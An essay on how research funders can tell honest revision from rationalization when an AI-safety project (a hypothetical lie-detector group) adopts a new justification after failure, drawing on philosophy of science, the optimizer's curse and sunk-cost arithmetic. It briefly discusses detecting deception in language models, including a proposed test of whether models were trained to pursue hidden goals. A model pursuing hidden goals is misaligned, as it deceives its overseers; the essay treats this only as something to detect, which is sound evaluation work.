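Elie Zahar and John Worrall argued in the 1970s that philosophers had paid too much attention to when a fact was discovered, and that what matters is whether the theorist used it to build the theory. Astronomers already knew about the odd behaviour of Mercury's orbit when Einstein developed general relativity, but Zahar claimed that Einstein hadn't used it, so it could support his theory as a new discovery would.

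By this standard, a route added after the failure can still be an honest revision. Suppose a fellowship programme that knew nothing of the detector's failure wrote to the group in April 2026, asking to send fellows because it thought highly of the trainees. The reason dates from after 12 March, but nobody came up with it to save the project. An early date doesn't rule out rationalization, either. A planning note from February 2026 that promotes training predates the result in the lab log, but a trainee may already have seen poor results in December.

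The weakness of this standard is that using a fact happens inside someone's head. Critics objected that a theorist's hopes and intentions have no bearing on how good her theory is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Gardner with a practical difficulty as well. A theorist who knows a fact may tailor her theory to it without noticing, so the best anyone can do is establish what she knew when she formed it. For a funder, that means checking the dated records for what anyone in the group knew when one of them first argued for the new route.

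### When it pays to look at the results first

Chen (2025), an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, argues in *Optimal Post-Hoc Theorizing* for choosing an idea after seeing the evidence. He models researchers who choose among ideas whose quality they can measure only with noise. A researcher who measures every idea and picks the one with the highest score will overrate it, but will still, on average, get a better idea than someone who picks before measuring. A funder who wants her money to do the most good should therefore want the detector group to examine closely what its eighteen months produced.

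Letting researchers see the data before they choose an idea causes trouble when some have much better theories than others. Researchers with bad theories search all the ideas for the highest score, and they meet the standard for publication more often than researchers with good theories, who consider only a few. When everyone has to commit before seeing the data, researchers with bad theories mostly pick weak ideas, which fail to meet that standard.

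In one simulation, Chen uses 100 ideas and sets the measurement error to twice the size of the real differences in quality. Half the theories narrow the 100 ideas to the best two, and the other half don't help distinguish between them. Published ideas are then about 30% worse when researchers look at the data first. This disadvantage disappears if the good theories rule out only the worst 75% of ideas, or if the real differences are about 1.4 times the measurement error.

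Chen concludes that modern economists should usually look at the data first, since they have huge datasets and theories of fairly even quality. The opposite seems true of alignment research, where researchers disagree about which routes could work at all and hardly anyone has been able to measure whether a given route made AI safer. Under those conditions, a reviewer has good reason to care about what people committed to beforehand.

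### The loophole of the long list

A leader who knows that a reviewer will look for earlier mentions can easily prepare by listing every benefit he can think of before he starts. A list can get long even when its writer isn't preparing for a review. *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2022), which Neel Nanda wrote in one to three hours while he was at Anthropic, gives 19 arguments he had heard for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. For example, researchers might audit a finished model for deception, give regulators something to enforce, help rival developers trust each other, or train a system to do a complex task and then study its internals to learn how to do it themselves.

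If an interpretability project has a long list of possible routes on file, it could abandon one route after another and show each time that it had already considered the next. Suppose the list covers 90% of the routes that anyone might later adopt. A rationalizer's new route will be on the list nine times in ten, and an honest reviser's hardly more often, so a funder learns almost nothing from finding it there.

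She learns more from how much weight the route had at the time. Nanda asked a small discussion group to rate each argument out of ten and published the resulting order. The group put speeding up other alignment research first, auditing for deception second, better prediction of future systems seventh, and helping rival developers to cooperate last. A project that had worked from this list in 2022 and now gave auditing for deception as its purpose would be moving to a route that people already rated highly. The list would give little support to a project that moved to cooperation between developers.

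To see how much difference the weights make, suppose that rationalizers choose whichever of the 19 routes suits the results, regardless of its earlier rank. They would choose one of the top three about 16% of the time. Suppose honest revisers tend to fall back on their next-best route, and so choose one of the top three 60% of the time. If a funder initially thinks a group is equally likely to be honest or rationalizing, a new route from the top three should raise the probability that the group is honest to 79%, and one from further down should lower it to 32%. The 60% is a guess, and honest people will sometimes have good reason to promote a route from near the bottom.

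Ratings are also easy to give without much thought. Nanda warned that his group's were off-the-cuff and that nobody should expect the participants to stand by them. Money and working time are better records of how much weight a project gave each route. If the detector group's 2024 budget set aside $20,000 of its $900,000 a year for teaching, the leader gave training a weight of about 2%, whatever he wrote under "benefits".

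Looking back on his post, Nanda thought it was better to keep many routes in mind than to reason backwards from one specific, fragile route. John Wentworth chose his "robust bottlenecks" for a similar reason. This is sensible advice for choosing what to work on, but a project with many possible justifications is also more likely to have one that looks good by luck.

### How good the best of several worthless routes will look

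Suppose a group has *k* routes, all with a true value of zero. It estimates the value of each with an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then adopts the route with the highest estimate. The chance that this estimate falls below *x* is Φ(*x*)ᵏ, because all *k* estimates must fall below *x*, and each does so with probability Φ(*x*).

| Routes available | How good the best one looks, on average (standard deviations) | Chance that at least one looks more than 1 good | Chance that at least one looks more than 2 good |
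|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16% | 2% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 40% | 7% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 58% | 11% |
| 19 | 1.84 | 96% | 35% |
| 30 | 2.04 | 99% | 50% |

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. People who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if nobody biased the estimates. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives the same figures, 0.85 for three options and about 2 for thirty.

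On average, the best of five worthless routes will look about 1.2 standard deviations better than it is, and the best of nineteen about 1.8. The relevant number is how many routes the leader would have accepted, which may be more than he examined. The leader who settled on training because it was the first respectable reason examined only one route, but if training had looked poor he would have tried the software, and then something else. If he had nineteen candidates and would have accepted any that looked at least one standard deviation better than worthless, he had a 96% chance of finding one, even if all of them were worthless.

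The effect is usually smaller in real lists. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, fixed an error in some of their simulated figures but confirmed that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart. Routes also overlap, as Nanda said of his own, so one mistake may inflate several estimates together. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best-looking of nineteen worthless routes seems only 1.3 standard deviations better than it is. But a team that is fond of its project will overrate every route on the list, which adds to the figures in the table.

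Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what one would have expected without it. If the real differences between routes are half as large as the errors, as in Chen's simulation, the standard formula keeps only a fifth of a route's estimated advantage, so a route that looks 1.8 standard deviations better than average counts as 0.36 better. If the real differences are 1.4 times the errors, the formula keeps about two-thirds.

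A ranking of routes recorded in advance removes much of the problem. If a group ranked training second in 2024 and moved to it in 2026 for that reason, it didn't pick training for looking good in 2026. The search for a new route therefore hasn't inflated the evidence about training that the group has gathered since 2024.

### Discoveries whose uses nobody could have named

All of this assumes that a competent researcher could have named the route in advance. Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, thinks that in the most valuable research this is often impossible. He was replying to *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Charbel-Raphaël, 2023), which reviews the proposed uses of interpretability and finds almost all of them inadequate. Ngo thought this was the wrong way to reason about new science, because nobody could have described the useful applications of electricity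 before knowing what it was, and Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy by its practical use. If a funder had demanded a list of uses from the first people to study electricity, they could only have listed nothing or made something up. A reviewer who penalizes a project for uses it didn't list in advance will therefore be hardest on the most original work.

Ngo also thought that alignment researchers do too much "backchaining" from the outcome they want and should do more "forward-chaining", following whatever line of investigation gives useful feedback and a better understanding of how the world works. He thought most machine learning researchers had the opposite fault. He saw interpretability as the best bet for a principled understanding of deep learning and considered that reason enough to do it, though he agreed that too many junior researchers were probably choosing it.

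He later extended the argument in *What just happened?*, the critique that recalls a colleague's defence of WebGPT. He argues there that rationalizing is easy in the field partly because people habitually justify research fairly directly by its consequences. On this view, a funder who insists on a theory of change encourages rationalization.

Ngo contrasts this habit with that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked on the theory of alignment. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Nate Soares (2018) explained that the purpose of solving MIRI's problems was "deconfusion", being able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense, rather than learning directly how to build a safe AI. His example is infinity. At ten, he had muddled thoughts about what happens when you add eight to it, as did the best mathematicians of 1700. By twenty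 he could think about it clearly, because later mathematicians had worked out the concepts. Similarly, Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with notes and diagrams on electromagnetism before James Clerk Maxwell put the same intuitions into three lines. Soares hoped that MIRI could do something like this for ideas such as "optimization" before anyone built a dangerous AI.

Ngo's examples of electricity and astronomy are weaker evidence than they seem, because he could only choose them after they had proved useful. Few people remember the inquiries that never did, so a funder can't use these examples to estimate how often exploration succeeds.

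He is right about the test, though. A reviewer can learn something from a missing route only if honest groups usually name theirs and rationalizers usually don't. If honest explorers and rationalizers who call their work exploration both name its eventual use one time in ten, the reviewer learns nothing when the old documents don't mention it.

But the detector group can't use this argument, because it promised companies a specific tool with a specific use. If its leader now says that the project was always basic research, that is another new route, and a reviewer should look for it in the old documents. MIRI would pass that check, because Soares said in 2018 that its work had no direct application. He also conceded that, for the time being, people would have to judge the work's progress mostly by abstract arguments, with few demonstrations to support them. This is honest, but it leaves a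 funder relying heavily on MIRI's own judgement.

Charbel-Raphaël has since moved somewhat closer to Ngo's view. In a review of his own post, he wrote that he had been dismissing the real value of understanding how models work and now had more sympathy for exploratory work whose uses nobody yet knows. He still thought researchers find it too easy to claim that an agenda will help without examining how.

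### Can anyone add impact afterwards?

*Why Retrofitting Research Impact Does Not Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that it's too late to look for impact once the results are in. It is part of a debate about business schools, which are under pressure to show that their research is useful to companies and governments. The center argues that the early stages determine whether research will matter, often irreversibly, through how the researchers define the question and whom they involve. It says that research designed for academics reaches academics, and that adding a communication strategy afterwards is largely cosmetic.

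The center offers no data, and one of its examples of good practice is its own work, but its argument fits the detector group fairly well. For eighteen months the trainees learned whatever the detector required. If safety teams needed people who could run large experiments, and the detector required only small ones, the leader can't make the training more relevant by rewriting the application. He could have made it more relevant in 2024 by asking the teams what they wanted.

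But the argument doesn't fit Faraday, who didn't have to ask Maxwell what theorists needed for his notes to prove useful. The center is writing about research for managers and officials, who already exist and can describe their problems. If a project claims to serve people like that, a reviewer can reasonably expect the researchers to have spoken to them early on, but that is too much to ask of someone studying a phenomenon that nobody understands yet.

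### What exploratory work can offer instead

A group that doesn't yet know its route can say so at the start and declare a time-limited period of exploration. During that period, it claims no particular use for its work and follows whatever looks promising. At the end, it commits to one route and tests it on evidence that played no part in the choice.

Worrall's account of light explains why the second step works. Physicists can calculate the wavelength of sodium light by passing it through two slits and measuring the pattern of light and dark bands. They can't cite the same bands as proof that light is a wave, because they used the bands to fill in a number that the theory left open. But the theory gains real support if, with that number filled in, it correctly predicts the pattern from a single slit.

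The detector group got the idea for the training route from the careers of its six trainees, so the two who have been hired can't also confirm it. The next intake can, and so can the four who haven't found jobs yet, provided nobody in the group already knows where they are going. The group's leader has already applied this standard to the detector, which he counted as a failure because it worked only on the group's own models.

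A fresh test makes a large difference even when a group has searched widely. With nineteen worthless routes, there was a 96% chance that at least one would look good by more than one standard deviation. If the group picks that route and estimates its value again from new evidence, with an error of the same size, the chance that it still looks that good is 16%. But the protection weakens as the group tests more routes. If it tests six worthless routes in turn and reports the first that passes, there is a 65% chance that at least one will pass.

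An honest group may still need more than one attempt. Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science, accepted that scientists will protect the core of a research programme by adjusting the assumptions around it. He asked only that each new version predict some unexpected fact, and he thought a programme that kept adjusting without making such predictions was pseudoscience. A project can likewise keep its topic and change its route, so long as the group can use each new route to predict something it hasn't yet seen.

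Fresh evidence may take a long time to arrive for work like MIRI's. In the meantime, a funder can ask whether people outside the group have used its concepts on problems the group hadn't considered. Soares listed several examples of MIRI's conceptual progress, including logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, but he was an insider. Outside researchers solving a problem of their own with one of these ideas would be better evidence.

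### When an unlisted route should count against a project

If the original plan omitted the new route or gave it little weight, a reviewer should count that against the project when the authors had promised something specific, could have seen the route at the time, and now offer little evidence for it that others can check. The case is much weaker if any one of these conditions is missing. For example, a group that declared itself exploratory in 2024 has broken no promise, and if the funder can read the hiring agreements that support the new route, it hardly matters whether the group considered that route beforehand.

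Whether a group could have foreseen the route is the hardest part to judge, because hindsight bias makes most things look foreseeable. It helps to check whether comparable groups were already claiming the route. If safety teams only began to struggle with hiring in 2025, the detector group had no reason to give training much weight in its application, so leaving it out is not evidence of rationalization. If three similar groups had applied in 2024 with training as their main purpose, the leader could have made the same case but chose a different one.

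Suppose the leader had considered the training route beforehand. Then he could have argued for it, but he gave it 2% of his budget. He now has to explain what raised his estimate of its value, and his only evidence is the two hires that drew him to the route. This doesn't show that he is dishonest, because a fair-minded leader might have overlooked the value of training until the first trainee got a job. But the funder should treat the route as one he found after the results, discount his estimate accordingly, and wait to see who hires the next intake of trainees.

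## Would the new route have justified starting the work?

Suppose the detector group had applied in May 2024 with training as its only purpose. It would have asked for $900,000 a year for two years, mostly to run detector experiments, and promised six people with experience of the internals of language models. A funder who would have turned that application down has reason to doubt the renewal application, which gives the same justification for the same kind of work. But she may still be right to let the group finish what it started.

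The two judgements are compatible because they are based on different costs. They may also involve different facts, since the funder knows more in 2026 than she did in 2024. She can test the new route in three ways.

| Version of the test | Facts | Cost | What it helps to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting then | Those available at the start | The whole project | Whether the authors chose well |
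| Starting today | Those available now | The whole project | Whether to fund similar projects |
| Continuing | Those available now | Only what remains | Whether to finish this project |

### Starting a project and finishing it

A hypothetical project takes ten researcher-months. The researchers could produce 1 unit of value a month on other work, but they expected 12 units from the project, so they were right to start. In the eighth month, the original route fails. They now expect the finished project to yield 6 units by a new route.

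Nobody should start this project today for those 6 units, because ten months of other work would yield 10. But the researchers have already spent eight of those months and can't get them back. Two more months on the project will yield 6 units, while two months of other work would yield 2, so they should finish it.

In general, let *V* be the value of the new route, *a* the value of a month spent on the best alternative, *M* the length of the whole project in months, and *m* the number of months left. Starting makes sense if *V* > *aM*, and continuing makes sense if *V* > *am*. In the example, if *V* is between 2 and 10 units, the project wasn't worth starting for the sake of the new route but is worth finishing. An honest group can then write, "We wouldn't have begun this project for its present benefits, but completing it will take only two months." A rationalizing group is likely to leave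 out the admission that it wouldn't have begun the project.

Whether the authors chose well depends on how the new route looked when they started. If training was worth 3 units in 2024, but widespread vacancies at safety teams have since raised its value to 12, a ten-month training project that would be sensible now would have been a mistake then.

### Benefits that the group already has

The 6 units are a reason to continue only if the project has yet to deliver them. A tool that is useless until it is finished delivers all its benefits at the end, but training delivers them month by month. If the 6 units accrue evenly over the ten months, the group already has 4.8 of them when the old route fails. The last two months would add 1.2, less than the 2 units available elsewhere, so the researchers should stop.

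The detector group makes this mistake in its renewal application. It justifies continuing by pointing to six trainees who "now have hands-on experience", but they'll keep that experience even if the project ends. The funder needs to know what the trainees, or their successors, would learn next.

She also needs to check which costs the group is asking her to ignore. If the first grant ends in September 2026, three months of funding, worth $225,000, will remain when the group applies for renewal in June. The continuing test applies to those three months, and she might let the group use them to finish a paper that would help the other four trainees find jobs. The renewal would pay for two further years, so it's a new start, and the funder should count its whole cost of $1.8 million. If a taught programme can train six people for $300,000, the training route can't justify that cost.

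A funder who only asks whether to continue a project can lose a lot even if every decision to continue is correct. Suppose a group runs five of the ten-month projects in a row. Each time, the original route fails in month eight, the group finds a 6-unit replacement, and the funder correctly lets it finish. After 50 months the group has produced 30 units, when other work would have produced 50. The mistakes were in the decisions to start, and the funder would have noticed the pattern if she had compared each project's output with what other work would have produced in the full ten months.

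### How a flattering estimate removes the margin

In the invented project, continuing beats stopping by 6 units to 2, so the decision would change only if the estimate for the new route were more than three times too high. This margin is less safe than it sounds, because a team that picks the best-looking of several routes will usually overestimate it, as the calculation with nineteen worthless routes showed.

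The formula behind Smith and Winkler's remedy gives the size of the discount to apply to the estimate. Suppose replacement routes for failed projects are worth nothing on average, and their true values vary about 0.7 times as much as the errors in estimating them. The formula then reduces the estimate to a third, from 6 units to 2. At that value, stopping would be as good as continuing, and it would be better if the last two months of work took three.

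The discount doesn't change the decision about starting, because the new route already failed that test at 6 units to 10. It matters most when the case for a project depends on how little work remains. That case requires both that the new route is valuable and that the work is nearly finished, which are the two most convenient claims for the group to make. An outsider can check the second claim by comparing how long the group said the previous stage would take with how long it took.

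### Why the best project for one aim is seldom the best for another

Gregory Lewis, who named the pattern "suspicious convergence," illustrates it with an invented conversation. Oliver argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. Eleanor replies that she mainly wants to improve human welfare. Oliver then says that donating to the opera is the best way to do that, too.

Oliver could be right, but it would be a remarkable coincidence. The arts contribute to welfare, so something that is good for one will tend to be good for the other. But welfare also depends on many other things, such as health and income. Among the thousands of causes that are merely decent for the arts, some will do far more for health or income than the opera does, and one of these will probably do the most for welfare overall. There may also be a trade-off at the extremes. Athletic people tend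 to be good at both running and throwing, but an elite sprinter trains in ways that don't help with the discus.

To see how large the gap can be, suppose a funder could score 100 possible projects on how well they serve an old aim and how well they serve a new one. Both sets of scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.5.

1. The best of the 100 on the old aim will score about 2.5 on average. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for the expected highest of *n* such scores, (0.2069 ln(ln *n*) + 0.942)⁴, which comes to 2.50 when *n* is 100.
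2. With a correlation of 0.5, a project's expected score on the new aim is half its score on the old one. The project that is best for the old aim should therefore score about 1.25 on the new aim.
3. The project that is best for the new aim scores about 2.5 on it, twice as much.

The second step is an instance of a general pattern in extreme scores that Lewis (2015) describes in *Why the tails come apart*. In his example, a factor has a correlation of 0.5 with an outcome, so someone four standard deviations above average on the factor should be only two above average on the outcome. (He calls 0.5 the R-square, but his arithmetic treats it as the correlation, which would make the R-square 0.25.) His explanation is that extreme scorers are rare. If there are ten people at four standard deviations in intelligence, there are around 500 at three, and a few of those 500 will also be unusually hard-working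 or lucky. The richest person is therefore more likely to come from the larger group.

A score of 1.25 is still respectable, since on average only about 17 of the other 99 projects would serve the new aim better. If the funder can afford twenty projects, this one has about a two-in-three chance of being among the best twenty for the new aim. If she can afford five, its chance of being among the best five is about one in three. So a project that was an excellent way to build detectors may well be a decent way to train people, and it isn't suspicious for a leader to claim only that. Similarly, Lewis finds it hard to believe that a vegan diet is best for animals, the environment, health and taste all at once, but easy to believe that it's best for animals, generally better for the environment and health, and worse for taste.

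The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption. Nobody has measured how closely the value of alignment projects by one route tracks their value by another, so the next table gives results for other correlations.

| Correlation between the aims | Expected score on the new aim of the project that is best for the old one | Chance that it is also the best for the new one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | About 11% |
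| 0.91 | 2.3 | 50% |

The last row draws on Gwern's simulations in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, which show that the two aims must be nearly identical before the same project has an even chance of being best for both. But this depends heavily on the number of options, and with three projects a correlation of about 0.43 is enough. Lewis likewise thinks convergence is less surprising when there are few options, when the aims are closely related, or when a few options are so far ahead that they win on almost any measure.

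A reviewer should therefore ask how many projects the group could realistically have done. If the detector group's staff, equipment and contacts left it only three possible projects, it's not very surprising that the one it chose for detectors is also the best of the three for training. Having few options doesn't help the group's case for a new grant, though, because the funder has many more than three.

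### When a belief changes and nothing else does

Lewis offers a warning sign that people can look for in themselves. They change their mind about an important question, but their views on closely related questions barely change. For example, someone becomes convinced that the far future matters more than anything else, which ought to affect which charities they support, but they keep supporting the same ones and acquire several new arguments for them. Lewis said he had once argued this way himself for global poverty charities, and he doubted that his decision to stay in medicine really followed from the merits.

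He also says such arguments tend to stop once the person has shown that their old cause does some good by the new standard and claimed that serving that standard directly would be speculative. They don't ask whether the old cause's indirect benefits are any less speculative, or whether another indirect route would be better. Nor do they change anything within the cause, although the poverty charities that do the most for the far future are unlikely to be exactly the ones that do the most for poor people now.

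Reviewers can turn these observations into two checks on a research project.

**Did the work change with the route?** A group that now exists to train people should work differently from one set up to build a detector. It might take on more trainees, choose problems for what they teach, ask safety teams which skills they lack, and spend more than $20,000 of its $900,000 a year on teaching. If the renewal application describes the same experiments, staff and budget, the leader is in effect claiming that a plan designed for detectors is also the best plan for training. By the convergence calculation, that is improbable, because there are many ways to spend $900,000 and he picked this one for another purpose.

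An unchanged plan can have innocent explanations. With two months left, reorganizing the project would not be worth the effort. A group may also have picked work that serves many routes, as John Wentworth says he did, so losing one needn't change much. A changed plan doesn't prove that the leader is honest, since he can rename a weekly meeting "the training seminar" in an afternoon. Changes to the budget and the trainees' timetables are harder to fake.

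**Does the evidence support the new route or only weaken the old one?** The detector's results in March 2026 showed that companies probably wouldn't use it, but gave no evidence about whether safety teams wanted to hire the trainees. Suppose that in 2024 the group would have valued the detector at 12 units and the training at 1. After the failure, the detector is worth perhaps half a unit, and the training is still worth 1. Training has become the project's "main contribution" only because the detector lost value, and the project's total value has fallen from 13 units to 1.5.

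If the leader now values training at 6 units, he needs separate evidence for the other 5. The two hires are some evidence, because they might not have happened, but they're weak support for multiplying the estimate by six. Reviewers can check this quickly by deleting every sentence about the old route from the new justification and reading what is left, which for the detector group is a claim that six people have experience.

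### Outreach as a case for interpretability

Charbel-Raphaël's 2023 critique of interpretability gives reviewers a real route to test. He tentatively suggested that outreach was the best reason he had found so far for doing the research. Interpretability is an engaging introduction to AI research and attracts technically able newcomers. It can also give the public vivid evidence about AI models. For example, researchers trained a small model on records of Othello games and found that it kept track of the board, which is useful evidence against the view that language models only parrot their training text. He thought it more useful still to show people that nobody really knows how these models work.

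He wasn't rationalizing, since he was criticizing the field and had no project to save. But if an interpretability group adopted outreach as its new route after its direct routes failed, a reviewer could test the change.

Given the full cost of the research, the new route looks weak, largely for reasons that Charbel-Raphaël gives. He complained that people expect interpretability to serve too many objectives at once, and advised them to pursue each one directly. For outreach, he suggested interviews, technical talks, benchmarks, and frightening demonstrations of existing models, where most of the work is editing the video and finding a good story. He thought that Rob Miles and AI Explained, who make videos about AI, had plausibly reduced the risks more than all interpretability research combined. He gave no evidence for that comparison, and Richard Ngo objected at the time that much of this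 part of the post was bare assertion. Still, a funder who wanted to inform the public would be unlikely to begin by hiring a team to reverse-engineer neural networks.

Charbel-Raphaël used interpretability in his own classes, but he already had enough material for ten hours of teaching, so he didn't need more. If other teachers are in the same position, outreach is a fair description of what earlier research achieved, but gives little reason to do more of it. Under the remaining-cost test, though, a team that has nearly finished working out how a model does something surprising could reasonably spend another two weeks turning the result into a demonstration for schools.

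A group that had really adopted outreach would also work differently. It would choose models and behaviours that laypeople care about, test its explanations on them, and count how many changed their minds. A group that still writes technical papers for other interpretability researchers hasn't changed its work to match its new route.

The evidence that interpretability attracts people is stronger than the evidence that attracting them does good. Charbel-Raphaël reported that 14 of the 16 final projects in a 2023 round of ARENA, a course that teaches engineering skills for AI safety, were on interpretability, and that Apart Research's interpretability hackathons drew about three times as many participants as its others. He took this as a sign that too many beginners were choosing the subject, and thought most would do more good elsewhere. He added that competition for interpretability places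 was fierce and that some people lost motivation when they failed to get one.

An ARENA organizer disputed this in the discussion under the post. He wrote that the final projects were there to teach engineering and teamwork, and that participants came away with mixed views on interpretability but a more uniformly positive view of technical safety research as a whole. His own alternative to interpretability had been a career in finance rather than another kind of safety research. The outreach route needs this kind of evidence about what people would otherwise have done, but this evidence comes from one person and from impressions of one course. A funder could get better evidence by asking past participants where they work now and what they had planned to do before they came.

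An outreach estimate will be too high if it counts only the recruits who went into safety and leaves out the harm. Elegant interpretability articles may also have drawn people into making AI more powerful, as Charbel-Raphaël suspected had happened with *Distill*, a journal known for its beautiful explanations of neural networks. Neither he nor his critics estimated the size of this effect.

Defenders of interpretability sometimes answer such doubts by showing that the research could help. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, a reply to Charbel-Raphaël, describes several ways in which understanding a model's internals might make deception detectable. Its author considers none of these stories more than 50% likely and concedes that none shows interpretability matters more than political coordination or simpler tests of how models behave. He concludes only that the world needs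 some interpretability research. A plausible story can justify that conclusion, but deciding to start a particular project requires comparing it with what else the same people and money could do.

### What a group can say in reply

**Joint benefits.** A project may be worth starting because it serves two aims reasonably well, even if it's the best choice for neither. In the model with 100 projects, if both aims matter equally, the project with the highest total score gets about 2.2 on each aim, for a total of about 4.3. The best project for either aim alone has a total of about 3.8. Gwern makes the general point that the best all-round candidate is rarely the best on any single trait.

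This also counts against the advice to pursue each aim directly. With money for two projects, the funder would get a total of about 8.1 from the two best all-rounders and about 7.5 from one specialist for each aim. The advice therefore needs another assumption, for example that people who design a project around one aim can do much better than anything already on the list. That seems likely for outreach, where a video-maker can work on a story that no research project would have produced.

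However, a group can use the joint-benefits reply only if it gave weight to both aims when it chose the project. An all-rounder that loses one aim still scores about 2.2 on the other, whereas a project chosen only for the lost aim scores 1.25. The detector group gave training about 2% of its budget, so it is much closer to the second case.

Under the principle of comparative advantage, people should do the work at which they have the greatest edge over others, even if another kind of work is more important in general. Charbel-Raphaël allowed for this when he said that most newcomers should do something other than interpretability, unless it was their strong comparative advantage. Interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind later appealed to the same principle when they changed direction.

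In the ten-month example, the reply changes the value of the alternative. If these researchers would produce only half a unit a month elsewhere, ten months of other work would yield 5 units, and the new route's 6 units would justify starting. A reviewer should ask what the researchers would actually do instead and how well they'd do it. Ideally, they'd have tried something else for a few weeks. A leader who has worked on detectors for ten years can make this reply more easily than a new trainee, and the 14 ARENA projects came from new trainees.

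**Some people would otherwise leave.** Several commenters on the 2023 post argued that researchers can't simply be moved between topics. They said interpretability gives quick feedback and is easy to enter for people who know machine learning, and many of them would lose interest or leave the field if a funder steered them towards something vaguer. If someone would otherwise go into finance, their time isn't taken from other research in the field, so any useful work they do is a gain. But if their salary could instead pay somebody who produces 1 unit a month, the funder is still comparing 10 units with 6. This argument applies fully to volunteers and people with their own funding, but it applies to grant applicants only if there's more money than good people to spend it on.

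The months a group has already spent are gone, but the skills it gained are still useful, so they belong in the calculation. Suppose the researchers in the example have learned enough to do a second project of the same kind in six months instead of ten. The project's 6 units would then equal what they could produce in six months of other work at 1 unit a month, so starting would be a close call.

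The same skills may also make the researchers better at other work. If they could now produce 1.5 units a month elsewhere, the six months would be worth 9 units, and the case for starting again would fail. The detector group can run experiments on the internals of language models, a skill that several other lines of safety research need. Their knowledge of which kinds of lie their own detector catches is hardly useful to anyone else. A leader who lists his team's skills should say which of them would be worthless in another project, because only those favour staying.

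Insiders who say that their subject is also the best means to a new goal may be biased, or they may know something that outsiders don't. Lewis doubts that accusing them of bias settles much, because almost anyone can return the accusation and the insiders can say they committed themselves only after weighing the evidence. He thinks that most of the insiders' claims are probably mistaken, but that it's hard to tell which. Leaders also argue for their own projects because funders ask them to, so a one-sided case may be only a response to that request.

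Lewis suggests looking at whole groups of people for evidence that an individual can't give:

- Insiders with real knowledge should do well on related questions. If interpretability researchers correctly predict which safety methods will later win acceptance, their opinion of their own subject deserves more trust.
- People who reason well may tend to move from one position to the other as they learn more. Several organizations had moved away from interpretability by the time of the 2023 critique, while others had started new teams, so the direction wasn't clear.
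- The order in which people meet two ideas shouldn't affect what they conclude. If those who began with interpretability call it the best form of outreach, and those who began with outreach rarely choose interpretability, at least one group is biased.

He also warns that the second kind of evidence can mislead. People hear about popular causes before obscure ones, so more of them will move from popular causes to obscure ones than the other way, regardless of which are better. Many newcomers to alignment start with interpretability, so some would leave it even if it were the best subject in the field.

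For the detector group, the third kind is the most practical. Recruiters at safety teams want skilled staff and have no attachment to detectors. The funder can ask them which of several training programmes they would pay for, without revealing which one has applied to her. If they rank the group's programme near the top at its full cost, the convergence between detectors and training is real, however the leader came to believe in it.

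## What outcome would now count as failure?

Suppose the recruiters rank the detector group's training near the top, and the funder renews the grant for two years. The group has already replaced one route to impact. If the training route runs into trouble, the leader could produce another, and he will probably believe in it. The funder can ask him now which result would make him give up the training route.

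The answer should be a failure condition, meaning an observable outcome, fixed in advance and with a date, that would lead the group itself to say the route has failed. An honest leader and one who rationalizes may both sign the same condition in good faith. Suppose the condition is that trainees can't find jobs by the set date. If that happens, the honest leader will accept that the route has failed, while the other is more likely to conclude that jobs were never the goal.

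### The parts of a usable condition

The leader might first offer, "We will reconsider if the training turns out not to be valuable." No event could oblige him to reconsider, because he decides what counts as valuable. A usable version would be:

"We will stop claiming training as a reason to fund us if fewer than three of the six people in our next intake have full-time jobs on safety teams elsewhere by 30 June 2028. The funder's programme officer will count the jobs. If we fail, we will use the last three months of the grant to finish our papers and will not apply for another."

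This has an observable outcome (jobs), a threshold (three of six), a date, a judge and a consequence. Without the date, the leader could always say the trainees were about to receive offers. If he were the judge, he could count a job moderating online comments as safety work. Without the consequence, the group could report the failure and carry on as before. The three months of pay also matter, because a leader whose staff lose their salaries the day after a bad result has a strong motive to explain it away.

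The same parts can turn two of the vaguest routes in research proposals into claims that could fail.

| | "Builds the field" | "Improves understanding" |
|---|---|---|
| Observable | Papers that use the group's published methods, by people who have never worked with the group | How many of ten test models the group classifies correctly |
| Failure threshold | Fewer than four papers | Fewer than eight models |
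| Date | 30 June 2028 | 30 June 2027 |
| Judge | Two researchers whom the funder picks from other institutions | The outside team that made the models |
| Consequence | The group drops the claim, and the funder stops paying to maintain the methods | The group stops claiming that it can tell what a model is trying to do |

In the right-hand column, an outside team prepares ten models, tossing a coin for each to decide whether to train it to pursue a hidden goal. The group then studies the models' internals and says which ones have such a goal. It passes if it gets at least eight right. Someone guessing would pass only 5% of the time, while a group with a 90% chance of being right about each model would pass 93% of the time. Google DeepMind's interpretability team recommends exercises of this kind and advises researchers to compare their methods with simple ones. If a student who only chats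 with the ten models also gets eight right, studying the internals has added nothing.

The rewritten conditions are narrower than the phrases they replace. For example, a group may build a field through conversations that never appear in papers. In that case, it can propose a different observable, such as what researchers elsewhere say when the funder asks what changed their plans.

### How demanding the threshold should be

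A condition is useful only if a worthless project would probably fail it. Philosophers of science call this property severity, and Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, bases her account of evidence on it. In *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (2026), she says a claim has passed a severe test when the method would very probably have given a less favourable result if the claim had been wrong.

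To work out how severe the condition on jobs is, the funder needs to know how many trainees would have found such jobs without the programme. Suppose 20% would have, and a good programme would raise that to 60%. If each trainee's success is independent of the others', the chances of passing are as follows.

| Jobs needed to pass, out of six trainees | Chance of passing if the programme adds nothing | Chance of passing if the programme works |
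|---|---|---|
| One | 74% | Over 99% |
| Two | 34% | 96% |
| Three | 10% | 82% |
| Four | 2% | 54% |

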